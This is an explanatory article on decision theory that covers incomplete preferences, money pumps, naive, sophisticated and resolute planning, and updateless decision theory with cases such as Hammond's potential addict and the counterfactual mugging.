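# Updateless, resolute, sophisticated and naive choice with incomplete preferences

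## What are incomplete preferences, and what can go wrong with them over time?

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. A single choice between two such options need not cause trouble, since the agent can take either without passing up something it prefers. Over a sequence of choices, however, the agent can end up with something worse than it could have had, even if it never acts against a preference.

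An agent's exposure to such losses depends on how it treats its later choices. A naive agent follows whichever plan looks best at the moment. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later do and plans around that. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it chose that plan earlier. An updateless agent acts on the policy that is best from a fixed earlier standpoint, whether or not it ever adopted that policy.

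### Preference, indifference and gaps

Decision theorists usually start from one relation, weak preference. Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Three further relations follow from it:

- strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not;
- indifference, X ~ Y: both hold;
- a preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

The completeness axiom requires that for any two options X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. It rules out only preferential gaps, where neither holds. Completeness, transitivity (if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z), independence and continuity together yield expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects by the probability-weighted average of a single utility function. The agents with incomplete preferences discussed here violate completeness but satisfy transitivity.

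John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded axiomatic expected utility theory, called the completeness axiom "very dubious" as an idealization (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory without it. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of people, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

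Someone who takes an orange when offered an orange or an apple may be indifferent between them, or may have a gap and be unable to compare them. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, Mandler (2009) concludes that one-shot choices cannot distinguish these two attitudes behaviourally. The difference shows when one of the options changes slightly. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a souring of an option as a version that is certainly worse in some dimension the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening is certainly better in such a dimension and otherwise the same. A− denotes a souring of A, and A+ denotes a sweetening.

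Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B, and prefers A+ to A. Then it must also prefer A+ to B. From A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, transitivity gives A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ also held, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts the preference for A+. So any improvement to A, however small, breaks the indifference. If the agent has no preference between A and B, and still has none between A+ and B, then it has a preferential gap between A and B rather than indifference.

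The standard example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. The version for preferences goes back at least to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published it and credited Howard Raiffa. Hare (2010) describes the same attitude as insensitivity to "mild sweetening". The sweetening has to be mild because a large enough improvement to the legal career may well make it the better option.

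This insensitivity also makes a gap differ in practice from indifference. If we only relabel the indifferences of an agent with complete preferences as gaps, the agent is no easier to exploit than before, as Gustafsson points out. He therefore requires by definition that a gap survive at least some souring. Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, gives a closely related criterion, on which two options are indifferent when exactly the same options rank above them and exactly the same rank below. In Raz's case, the improved legal career ranks above the original one but not above the musical career, so the original legal career and the musical career are not indifferent by this criterion.

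The test relies on transitivity, and Raleigh bases an objection on this in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. Someone who assumes completeness can conclude instead that the preferences violate transitivity, and the small improvement alone doesn't settle which axiom to give up. This is a fair objection to using the example as proof that gaps are rational. It is a weaker objection to using the test to distinguish two attitudes in an agent whose preferences are transitive.

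### Where gaps come from

One source of incomplete preferences is a conflict between values that are hard to compare. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines a man named Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody; the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. However long he reflects, Ashraf may conclude neither that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people nor the reverse. Sen insists that this can be the result of completed reasoning rather than laziness. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs of outcomes; for instance, he prefers losing Nineveh to losing the whole of Syria.

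Sen separates such settled gaps from tentative ones, which more information or thought would close. Tentative gaps matter too, because an agent may have to choose before they finish thinking, a point he had already made in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). But a comparison that an agent has yet to make is not always a gap. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one were to compare them. On this account, an agent with complete preferences need not store every ranking, just as a calculator does not store every sum.

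Philosophers disagree about what examples like Raz's show about value. Some hold that one career is better or that the two are equally good, but that we do not know which. John Broome and others hold that "better than" is vague. Chang holds that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par". None of these views settles what an agent's preferences are. According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either to the other. Two people could then rank the careers in opposite ways without error, and neither would have a gap in their preferences. Gaps are therefore understandable when values are hard to compare, but no one is required to have them.

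Gaps in preferences also arise when an agent judges by several standards that disagree. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes agents who regard more than one utility function as a reasonable basis for decision and reach no overall judgment where the functions conflict. Some formal decision aids produce gaps similarly. In a simplified example from Cailloux and Destercke (2017), *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, x counts as at least as good as y if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless y beats it by 2 or more on some criterion. If x = (0, 0, 2) and y = (1, 1, 0), x does not count as at least as good as y, because it does at least as well on only one criterion. Nor does y count as at least as good as x, because x beats it by 2 on the third criterion. The method therefore leaves the two unranked, however precisely the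 criteria are specified. Imprecise beliefs about the world can also create gaps.

Some evidence suggests that real people have incomplete preferences, though its force depends on what one means by a preference. Cailloux and Destercke report an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two clean-up programmes for a polluted beach, a full one at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the full one. Cailloux and Destercke count such reversals against completeness because they define a preference as an attraction that does not change when irrelevant details do. However, the experiment does not apply the sweetening test, and people with complete rankings that shift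 with the form of the question would give the same answers.

### Several utility functions in place of one

A utility function assigns each option a number, and an agent with complete preferences prefers the option with the higher number. A single utility function cannot represent preferences with gaps of the kind just described. The online essay *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom as a pizza topping but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" means equal utility, then mushroom and pepperoni both have the same utility as anchovy and therefore as each other, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

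A set of utility functions represents incomplete preferences better than a single function does. Let U be a set of functions such that X ≿ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U. It follows that the agent strictly prefers X to Y when every function ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015, *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*). The agent is indifferent when every function ranks X and Y equally. The agent's preferences have a gap between X and Y when one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher.

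Three options will serve as the example from here on. They have scores on two standards, and each standard supplies one utility function.

| Option | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| A− | 7 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

One can think of A as the legal career, B as the musical one, and the standards as pay and artistic satisfaction. A− is then the same legal career with pay one point lower. A is better than A− on pay and equal on satisfaction, so A ≻ A−. The standards disagree about A and B, so A ∥ B. They still disagree when A− replaces A, because A− scores higher than B on pay (7 to 3) and lower on satisfaction (3 to 8), so A− ∥ B.

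A strict preference needs only one function to rank the better option higher. Alcantud and colleagues also study a stricter kind of representation, named after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, in which every function must rank the preferred option strictly higher. The two scores above do not form such a representation, because A and A− tie on the second standard. This tie also means that an agent who looked only at the second standard could pick A− even when A was available.

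Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, show that the representation exists under weak conditions unless the set of utility functions has to be finite. If the functions don't have to be continuous, every reflexive and transitive preference relation has such a representation (reflexive means that X ≿ X always holds). To construct it, let u_Z assign 1 to every option that the agent weakly prefers to Z, and 0 to the rest, for each option Z. If X ≿ Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so u_Z(X) ≥ u_Z(Y) for every Z. Conversely, if u_Z(X) ≥ u_Z(Y) for every Z, then u_Y(X) ≥ u_Y(Y). Since u_Y(Y) = 1 by reflexivity, u_Y(X) must also be 1, which means X ≿ Y.

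The utility functions in this construction are a way to represent the agent's preferences, and need not be standards that anyone holds. So the existence of a representation does not show that the agent is torn between several points of view, although it is often natural to read it that way. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) suggests another reading, in which a set of utilities reflects an agent's lack of confidence in its own tastes.

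For lotteries, the functions should also value each lottery by its expected utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of such functions can represent preferences that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, provided the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. The result does not extend to every setting, and McCarthy and colleagues construct counterexamples in spaces of uncountably many dimensions.

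### Choosing without a best option

An agent with incomplete preferences may face a menu with no best option. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no available alternative is strictly preferred to it. Every optimal option is maximal, and when preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal. But if A and B are incomparable for the agent and are the only options on the menu, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

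The usual rule for such agents is that they may choose any maximal option. Sen defends this rule by arguing that reason can rule out inferior options even where it cannot identify a best one, and that requiring a best one would leave the agent unable to choose. He cites Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, though either would have served it well. Chang disagrees, holding that a choice has an objective justification only if some positive relation holds between the options, such as one being better or the two being on a par. On this view, no choice between truly incomparable options is justified.

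Whether the rule permits an option depends on what else is on the menu. From A, A− and B, the agent may choose A or B, but not A−, because it prefers A to A−. If A is removed, A− becomes maximal even though neither A− nor the agent's preferences have changed, because the agent does not prefer B to A−.

### Two choices in a row

A decision tree represents a sequence of choices. It has choice points, conventionally drawn as squares, where the agent chooses a branch; chance points, drawn as circles, where a chance event determines the branch; and outcomes at the ends of the branches. A plan specifies a choice for every choice point the agent might reach. It leads to a single outcome if it meets no chance points, and otherwise to a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent can compare plans by comparing what they lead to, and a plan is dominated if the agent strictly prefers another plan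 that was available at the start.

The example has two choice points and no chance events. At the first, the agent either keeps A or gives it up. If it gives A up, it chooses between A− and B at the second. The agent knows the whole tree in advance, and its preferences do not change. Ignoring what it would do at choice points it doesn't reach, it has three plans: keep A; give up A and take B; or give up A and take A−. Keeping A dominates the last plan.

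The agent now applies the rule at each choice point to the plans that are still open. At the start, the plan of giving up A and taking B is maximal because the agent does not prefer A to B, so it may give up A. At the second choice point only A− and B remain, and the agent does not prefer B to A−, so it may take A−. These two permitted steps leave it with (7, 3) when it could have had (8, 3) by keeping A. The loss can grow if someone repeats the offer, each time with one point less on the first standard. The gap between the option in hand and B persists down to (4, 3), and B becomes strictly better only at (3, 3).

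If the agent had been indifferent between A and B, rather than unable to rank them, it would have preferred B to A−, and the rule would have stopped it from choosing A− at the second choice point. More generally, Mandler finds that a sequence of trades never leads to an inferior outcome if the agent is indifferent between the options in each trade, but may do so if the agent cannot rank them.

Gustafsson calls this tree the Single-Souring Money Pump. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, through its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. In the best-known money pump, the agent has cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a little for every trade because it wants every trade. The agent in this tree doesn't prefer either of its two steps to the alternative, so its preferences allow the loss but don't require it. It could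 keep A or give it up for B, and would have nothing to regret either way.

When the loss does occur, it is still hard to say what has gone wrong. The agent knew the tree, and knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free looks irrational. Gustafsson argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational while the agent's preferences and beliefs are rational, then some choice within the sequence must be irrational. But taking A− is hard to fault, because by then A is out of reach and neither remaining option is better than the other. Faulting that choice would mean letting an unavailable option decide between the two that remain. That would violate separability, the principle that what is rational at a point in a tree depends only on what can still be reached from there. Giving up A is also hard to fault, since it is how the agent gets B, and the agent does not prefer A to B.

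## How do naive, sophisticated and resolute agents choose?

Whether the agent in that tree ends up with A− depends on the procedure it uses to connect its present choice with its later one. Economists developed the main procedures for agents whose preferences are complete at every moment but change over time. The procedures are easier to follow in that setting because the agent can rank any two options whenever it has to choose.

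### The procedures

In the narrowest sense, a myopic agent doesn't plan. It takes the immediate option it likes best, as though no further choice would follow. Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, instead applies "myopic" to agents that look ahead but don't consider whether they will keep to their plans. Here, those agents count as naive. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all plan, and they choose as follows.

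- **Naive choice.** The agent lists the plans that are still open, ranks them by its present preferences and takes the first step of the best one. At the next choice point it starts afresh, with whatever preferences it has by then.
- **Sophisticated choice.** The agent begins at the end of the tree. For each of the last choice points, it works out what it will choose there, given the preferences it will have there, and deletes the other branches. It then moves back one choice point and repeats the step, a method known as backward induction. The plans that survive are the ones it will carry out, and it picks the best of these by its present preferences.
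- **Resolute choice.** The agent ranks all the plans at the start and adopts the best. At every later choice point it takes the step that this plan prescribes.

Backward induction isn't enough when the agent will be indifferent between options at some later point, because its preferences then don't settle what it will do. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, therefore treats sophisticated planning as backward induction plus a tie-breaking rule. Options that the agent cannot rank raise a harder version of the same problem.

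### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond gave the standard example in 1976. An agent decides whether to try a drug and, if it does, later decides whether to stop or carry on. At the start, it ranks a limited trial above abstinence, and abstinence above addiction. Once it has tried the drug, it prefers carrying on to stopping. The agent knows all this in advance.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Outcome |
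|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Try the drug, meaning to stop | Carry on | Addiction |
| Sophisticated | Refuse the drug | None | Abstinence |
| Resolute | Try the drug, meaning to stop | Stop | Limited trial |

The naive agent abandons its plan and ends with the outcome it ranked last at the start. The sophisticated agent avoids that outcome, but only by treating the limited trial as unavailable, even though its own later preference is the only obstacle. The resolute agent gets the outcome it ranked first at the start, but it has to stop when it would rather continue.

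A sophisticated agent can sometimes do better by precommitting, which changes the decision tree by removing a later option. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and sail on, but he knew that he would want to steer towards them once he heard their song. With no rope on board, a sophisticated Ulysses would block his ears. With a rope, he can have the crew tie him to the mast, so that he hears the song and survives. A resolute Ulysses would need no rope, because he would keep his course even with his hands free to steer towards the Sirens.

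### From Strotz to Hammond

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) considered a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period. The person weights the utility of future consumption by a discount function λ, which depends on how far off the consumption is. These weights change as the dates get closer, so the plan that was best yesterday may not be best today. Strotz proved that the person will keep confirming the original plan if and only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means discounting at a constant rate. The relative importance of consumption in 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. A preference for a particular date, such as wanting champagne on one's birthday, causes no inconsistency, because it depends on the calendar date rather than on how far off that date is.

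Under other functions, the agent's preferred plan can change over time. Suppose an agent has 120 units to consume over three periods, gets utility log x from consuming x in a period, and always gives each later period half the weight of the present one. This is a simple form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the model that Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) start from in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*. In period 1 the weights are 1, ½ and ½. Because utility is logarithmic, the best plan divides the units in proportion to the weights, into 60, 30 and 30. In period 2 the weights on the two remaining periods are 1 and ½, so the agent now prefers to divide its remaining 60 units into 40 and 20.

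A naive agent therefore consumes 60, 40 and 20. A sophisticated agent foresees the later division, but its best choice in period 1 is still to consume 60, so it ends up with the same consumption. It differs from the naive agent only in that it would give up as much as about 3.5 of its 120 units for a device that locked in the original plan. A resolute agent follows that plan without giving up anything, and consumes 60, 30 and 30.

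Someone who observed only the consumption could not tell the naive agent from the sophisticated one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that an agent's actions do not reveal a plan that it abandons. Behavioural economists therefore look for "smoking guns", cases in which agents give something up to restrain themselves. Strotz gave himself as an example, since he took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest.

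Strotz recommended two responses to a person who foresees the conflict. The first is precommitment, which he thought was always preferred under certainty. He thought it was rare because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes it valuable to keep options open. The second is "consistent planning", or sophisticated choice, which means choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz did not count resoluteness as a third response. He thought it was not rational to follow a plan that is no longer the best merely because it once was.

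Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and economists have often modelled sophisticated choice as a game between successive selves. Siniscalchi objects that this does not explain what it means for a single person to plan consistently. He shows how to define sophistication from a single set of preferences over whole decision trees, held at the start. Under this definition, a sophisticated potential addict values trying the drug with the freedom to stop and trying it with no way to stop equally, because they know they would not stop. They would rate a trial with a forced stop higher than either.

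Hammond (1976) asked whether the choices of such agents still express a preference. According to his abstract, which appears in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, naive and sophisticated choices are coherent, under special assumptions, only when the two procedures coincide. Otherwise neither corresponds to a preference relation. The potential addict illustrates this. When the only possible outcomes are the trial and abstinence, the agent ends with the trial. With only abstinence and addiction, it ends with abstinence. With only addiction and the trial, its only choice comes after it has tried the drug, and it ends with addiction. Its choices between pairs therefore form a cycle, although its preferences at each moment are orderly.

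### Three conditions in conflict

The cases so far put three conditions in conflict. Edward McClennen stated all three explicitly in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which introduced resolute choice, and Lotito summarizes his argument.

*Separability*, discussed in the previous section, requires an agent to choose at any point in a tree as it would if the tree began there, regardless of its earlier plans.

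*Dynamic consistency* is used here in McClennen's sense, which requires an agent to choose at later points as it planned to choose. Siniscalchi uses another common sense, which requires the agent's *preferences* to agree over time, so that a course of action that is best at a later point was also best from an earlier one. The sophisticated agent in the drug example is dynamically consistent in McClennen's sense but not in Siniscalchi's, because it carries out its plan even though its preferences conflict.

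*Normal-form and extensive-form coincidence* requires an agent to reach the same result whether it chooses a whole plan at once, with no chance to revise it, or step by step. The normal form of a decision tree is the list of its plans, and the extensive form is the tree itself.

An agent whose preferences never conflict over time can satisfy all three. When they conflict, each procedure gives up something different.

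| Agent | Separability | Dynamic consistency | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps | Gives up | Gives up |
| Sophisticated | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |
| Resolute | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |

In the drug example, an agent choosing a whole plan at once would choose the limited trial. The sophisticated agent refuses the drug when it has to choose step by step, so it violates coincidence. The resolute agent chooses the limited trial either way. It violates separability because, if the tree had begun at the second choice, it would have had no plan to keep and would have carried on taking the drug.

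Hammond argued in 1988 that conditions of this kind together support the standard axioms of expected utility theory. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates the argument, which requires a decision theory to apply to every finite decision tree. The theory must permit the same choices at a choice point whether that point is treated as part of a larger tree or as the start of its own, a condition close to separability. If two trees make the same outcomes available, the outcomes that can result from permitted choices must also be the same. Hammond proves that an agent who meets these conditions chooses as if maximizing a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the independence axiom.

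The agent of the previous section, which has preferential gaps, cannot meet all of these conditions if it follows the usual rule of choosing any maximal option in single choices. Under that rule, it may choose A or B when offered A, A− and B all at once. In the tree where it must give up A to reach the other two, Hammond's second condition permits both A− and B at the second choice, because the agent may take either when it faces only those two. The outcomes it may reach in the whole tree are then A alone, A− and B, or all three. None of these sets consists of just A and B, so an agent that meets the second condition violates the third.

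Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, concludes that his updated conditions exclude preferences on which outcomes are incomparable. However, he defines y as weakly preferred to z whenever the agent may choose y from the two, which makes the relation complete by definition. An agent with incomplete preferences then fails his test because the relation is not transitive. B is classed as indifferent to both A and A−, although the agent prefers A to A−. The theorem shows what such an agent must give up, but it is an argument against giving up separability only if separability has independent support. Hammond defends it on the grounds that an agent who has reached a certain point in the tree really faces only the rest of it, which he thinks makes his second condition "almost tautological".

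### Machina, McClennen and resoluteness

Resolute choice entered the debate as a reply to Hammond, in defense of agents who violate the independence axiom. These agents' tastes stay the same, but the way they evaluate risks can make them want to abandon their own plans.

Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989) illustrates the reply with a mother who has a single treat for two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she prefers a coin toss to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again. The mother answers that he has had his chance. By separability the son is right, since the first toss is over. Machina sides with the mother, holding that an agent who cares about a risk as a whole should not disregard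 the part it has already borne.

A sophisticated agent in this position can suffer a sure loss. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent prefers bets with known chances, so it would rather win 100 on red than win 100 on black or yellow with a tiny bonus. The agent can go up or down.

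- If it goes up, someone tosses a coin. After heads it chooses between 100 on red and 100 on black plus a sure bonus of 2ε. After tails it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.
- If it goes down, it wins 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. It also receives ε whatever happens.

The chance of winning after going down is exactly one third, because black and yellow together make up two thirds of the urn and the coin selects between them. The sophisticated agent foresees that after going up it will bet on red, which also wins with a chance of one third but carries no bonus, so it goes down. But going up and betting on black after heads and on yellow after tails would have won in the same cases as going down, with a bonus of 2ε instead of ε, so the agent has given up ε for certain. Such agents may also pay to avoid free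 information if learning it would lead them to choose in ways they now want to prevent.

A resolute agent goes up and carries out the better plan. This requires it to bet on black after heads, even though it then prefers red. Jaffray then changes the tree so that tails offers black again instead of yellow, and going down pays nothing. The agent can no longer combine bets on black and yellow to cancel out the uncertainty about the urn. The best plan at the start is now likely to be to bet on red after either heads or tails, so the resolute agent would bet on red after heads. Its options after heads are the same as before, but its choice differs because of what tails would have offered.

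McClennen defends resoluteness on pragmatic grounds. He regards a principle of choice as a requirement of rationality only if violating it leads an agent to pursue its aims less effectively. Resolute agents violate separability and do better than sophisticated ones, so he concludes that rationality does not require separability. This reverses the order of Hammond's argument, and it leaves open whether an agent can choose resolutely when the time comes.

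McClennen answers that worry with a condition he calls intrapersonal optimality. As Lotito explains it, one can expect resoluteness when failing to be resolute would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off. Whether the potential addict meets this condition depends on its later preferences. Suppose that after trying the drug it ranks addiction first, a limited trial second and abstinence last. Without resoluteness it would have abstained, so even the later self gains from the plan to try the drug and then stop. If withdrawal is so unpleasant that the later self would rather never have started, only the earlier self gains, and the condition gives no assurance that the agent will stop.

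The condition can also leave the plan undetermined. Suppose an agent can stop at its first choice and get P, or stop at its second and get Q, and at its third must take R or S. At the first and third choices it ranks R ≻ S ≻ P ≻ Q, but at the second it ranks S ≻ Q ≻ R ≻ P. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take R at the third choice, so it expects to stop at the second and get Q. It therefore stops at the first and gets P. A naive agent continues at the first choice in the hope of R and at the second in the hope of S, and ends with R, which it prefers to P at every choice. A naive agent can thus do better than a sophisticated one, a result that Lotito traces to Grout's work of 1982. Both R and S are better than P at every choice, so intrapersonal optimality does not determine which one to plan for. Lotito suggests that the agent's selves would have to bargain.

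### Two readings of resoluteness

McClennen's account supports two readings. On the first, resoluteness is a power of internal commitment. The agent adopts a plan, later prefers to depart from it, and carries it out anyway. On the second, resoluteness is sensitivity to the earlier parts of the tree. The agent evaluates a choice differently when it is part of a larger problem than when it stands alone. A potential addict who evaluates choices this way may prefer to stop, given the path that led there, and so has no contrary preference to override. Machina's mother fits this second reading, since she has no wish to toss again.

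The two readings of resolute choice differ for an agent that reaches the middle of a tree without ever having adopted a plan. A power of commitment makes no difference to this agent, because it has no plan to keep, but the earlier parts of the tree can still matter to it. Updateless choice also doesn't require the agent to have adopted a policy earlier, so it is closer to the second reading, on which the past itself matters. Hammond replies to this reading that if a past resolution really matters, it belongs in the description of the outcomes, so that "stopping as resolved" and "breaking a resolution" become different options. Once the outcomes include this, the agent no longer violates separability, and resolute choice looks less like a rival to the standard theory. The commitment reading preserves the disagreement with the standard theory, but it requires the agent to act against what it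 now prefers.

### Wise choice and other compromises

Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed an intermediate policy, "wise choice", in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). Roughly, a wise agent looks ahead as a sophisticated agent does, but it can also hold to a plan when sophistication alone would leave it with a dominated one. In Jaffray's tree it would go up and keep to the bets on black and yellow. A wise agent needs to act against a present preference only in such cases, but it then needs the same ability to be resolute as McClennen's agent.

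Jaffray looks for the least commitment that might be enough. In his "justifiable choice", the only promise each self makes is to take steps that belong to some undominated plan. A plan is dominated if another does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case. The agent removes all other steps from the tree and then chooses in a sophisticated way among the rest. This protects it against money pumps and against paying to avoid information. It does not always prevent a dominated plan, because the agent may take one step from one undominated plan and the next from another, and the combination can be worse than either. Jaffray therefore proposes a closer form of cooperation, in which the agent works backwards through the tree, building its plan from pieces that already belong together in a single undominated plan.

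## How does an updateless agent differ from a resolute one?

Sometimes an agent learns that it faces a decision problem only after part of the problem is over. A resolute agent then has no plan to follow, but an updateless agent can still follow the policy that would have been best to choose at the start.

### Choosing from the prior

Wei Dai proposed this way of choosing in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Dai asks how an artificial agent should decide if it knows its own source code. The agent's decision procedure S takes an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and observations, and returns an output Y. For each possible Y, the agent works out what would happen in every world it originally thought possible if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected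 utility, weighting the worlds by their original probabilities.

An ordinary expected utility maximizer updates its probabilities before it chooses, discarding the worlds that its observations rule out and rescaling the probabilities of the others. It then takes the act with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities. Dai's agent chooses without updating, which is why the theory later became known as updateless decision theory.

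An agent that skips the step can still respond to evidence, because its output can depend on its input. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability of red before each draw, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to state the share of red balls among those left. That is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball, the same probabilities that Bayesian updating gives. For an expected utility maximizer, the two ways of choosing differ only when what it would do after one observation affects how well it does after another.

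### The counterfactual mugging

The standard case of this kind comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), published five months before Dai's theory. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega has tossed a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

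Paying now brings the agent nothing. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing was worth $0. Even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, paying is the better policy as long as it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment, since one percent of $10,000 is $100.

The four kinds of agent choose differently here, and their choices also depend on whether they learn of the offer before Omega makes its prediction and tosses the coin, or only after the coin lands tails.

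| Agent | Offer known in advance | Offer learned after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay, then refuses | Refuses |
| Sophisticated | Expects to refuse, and refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute | Plans to pay, and pays | Has no plan, and refuses |
| Updateless | Pays | Pays |

An agent that refuses on tails would have got nothing on heads either, because Omega would have foreseen the refusal. A sophisticated agent with advance notice can avoid this by signing a contract, suggested by Nesov, under which it forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it fails to pay Omega. Paying Omega then costs less than refusing, and a sophisticated agent that cares only about expected money would pay almost $4,950 for such a contract. If the offer comes as a surprise, it is too late to sign a contract or adopt a plan.

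The surprise version therefore distinguishes resolute from updateless agents, at least if resoluteness is the ability to carry out commitments. If resoluteness is instead sensitivity to earlier parts of the decision tree, a resolute agent may pay too. A resolute agent may also pay if it resolved long ago to honour every commitment it would have wanted to make, but it would then be hard to distinguish from an updateless agent.

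A resolute agent that hears of the offer in advance may still hear of it too late to commit to paying. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article in LessWrong's wiki, distinguishes agents that value an act by what it causes from agents that value it by what it is evidence for. Suppose that Omega bases its prediction on a scan of the agent, and that the agent hears of the offer after the scan but before it learns how the coin landed. If it values acts by what they cause, it will not commit to paying, because nothing it does now can change the scan. If it values acts as evidence, it will still commit, because committing is evidence of what the scan showed. So a resolute agent of the causal kind must adopt the plan to pay before the scan. Dai's agent has no such deadline, because it treats its own output and Omega's prediction as results of the same computation.

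The wiki article also mentions a reason to pay that doesn't require being updateless. An agent that might be the copy inside Omega's simulation could pay for the sake of the original. If it cares about the original's money, a 1% chance of being the copy is enough, because 0.01 × $10,000 is slightly more than 0.99 × $100.

Many people find it absurd to hand over $100 because of what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. A symmetrical variant makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gains nothing. Yet at the moment of choice, refusing still looks $100 better, because the $10,000 doesn't depend on whether the agent pays now.

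Whether paying is the best policy depends on the prior. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent keeps using this p even after it meets Omega and knows it won't meet No-mega. The choice of prior therefore matters more for an updateless agent than for one that updates, because the updateless agent does not use later evidence to correct the weights by which it ranks policies.

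### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's first version chose one output at a time, for the input the agent had received. He expected the outputs for different inputs to be coordinated automatically, since the same procedure produces them all, but in 2010 he found a case where they are not.

Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options appear to earn nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options appear to earn $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets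 anything.

Dai's remedy was for each copy to ignore its input at first and compare whole policies. There are four: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are equally good and better than the first two. Because the copies run the same code, they both pick the same one of these two policies, and each then takes the action that policy assigns to its number.

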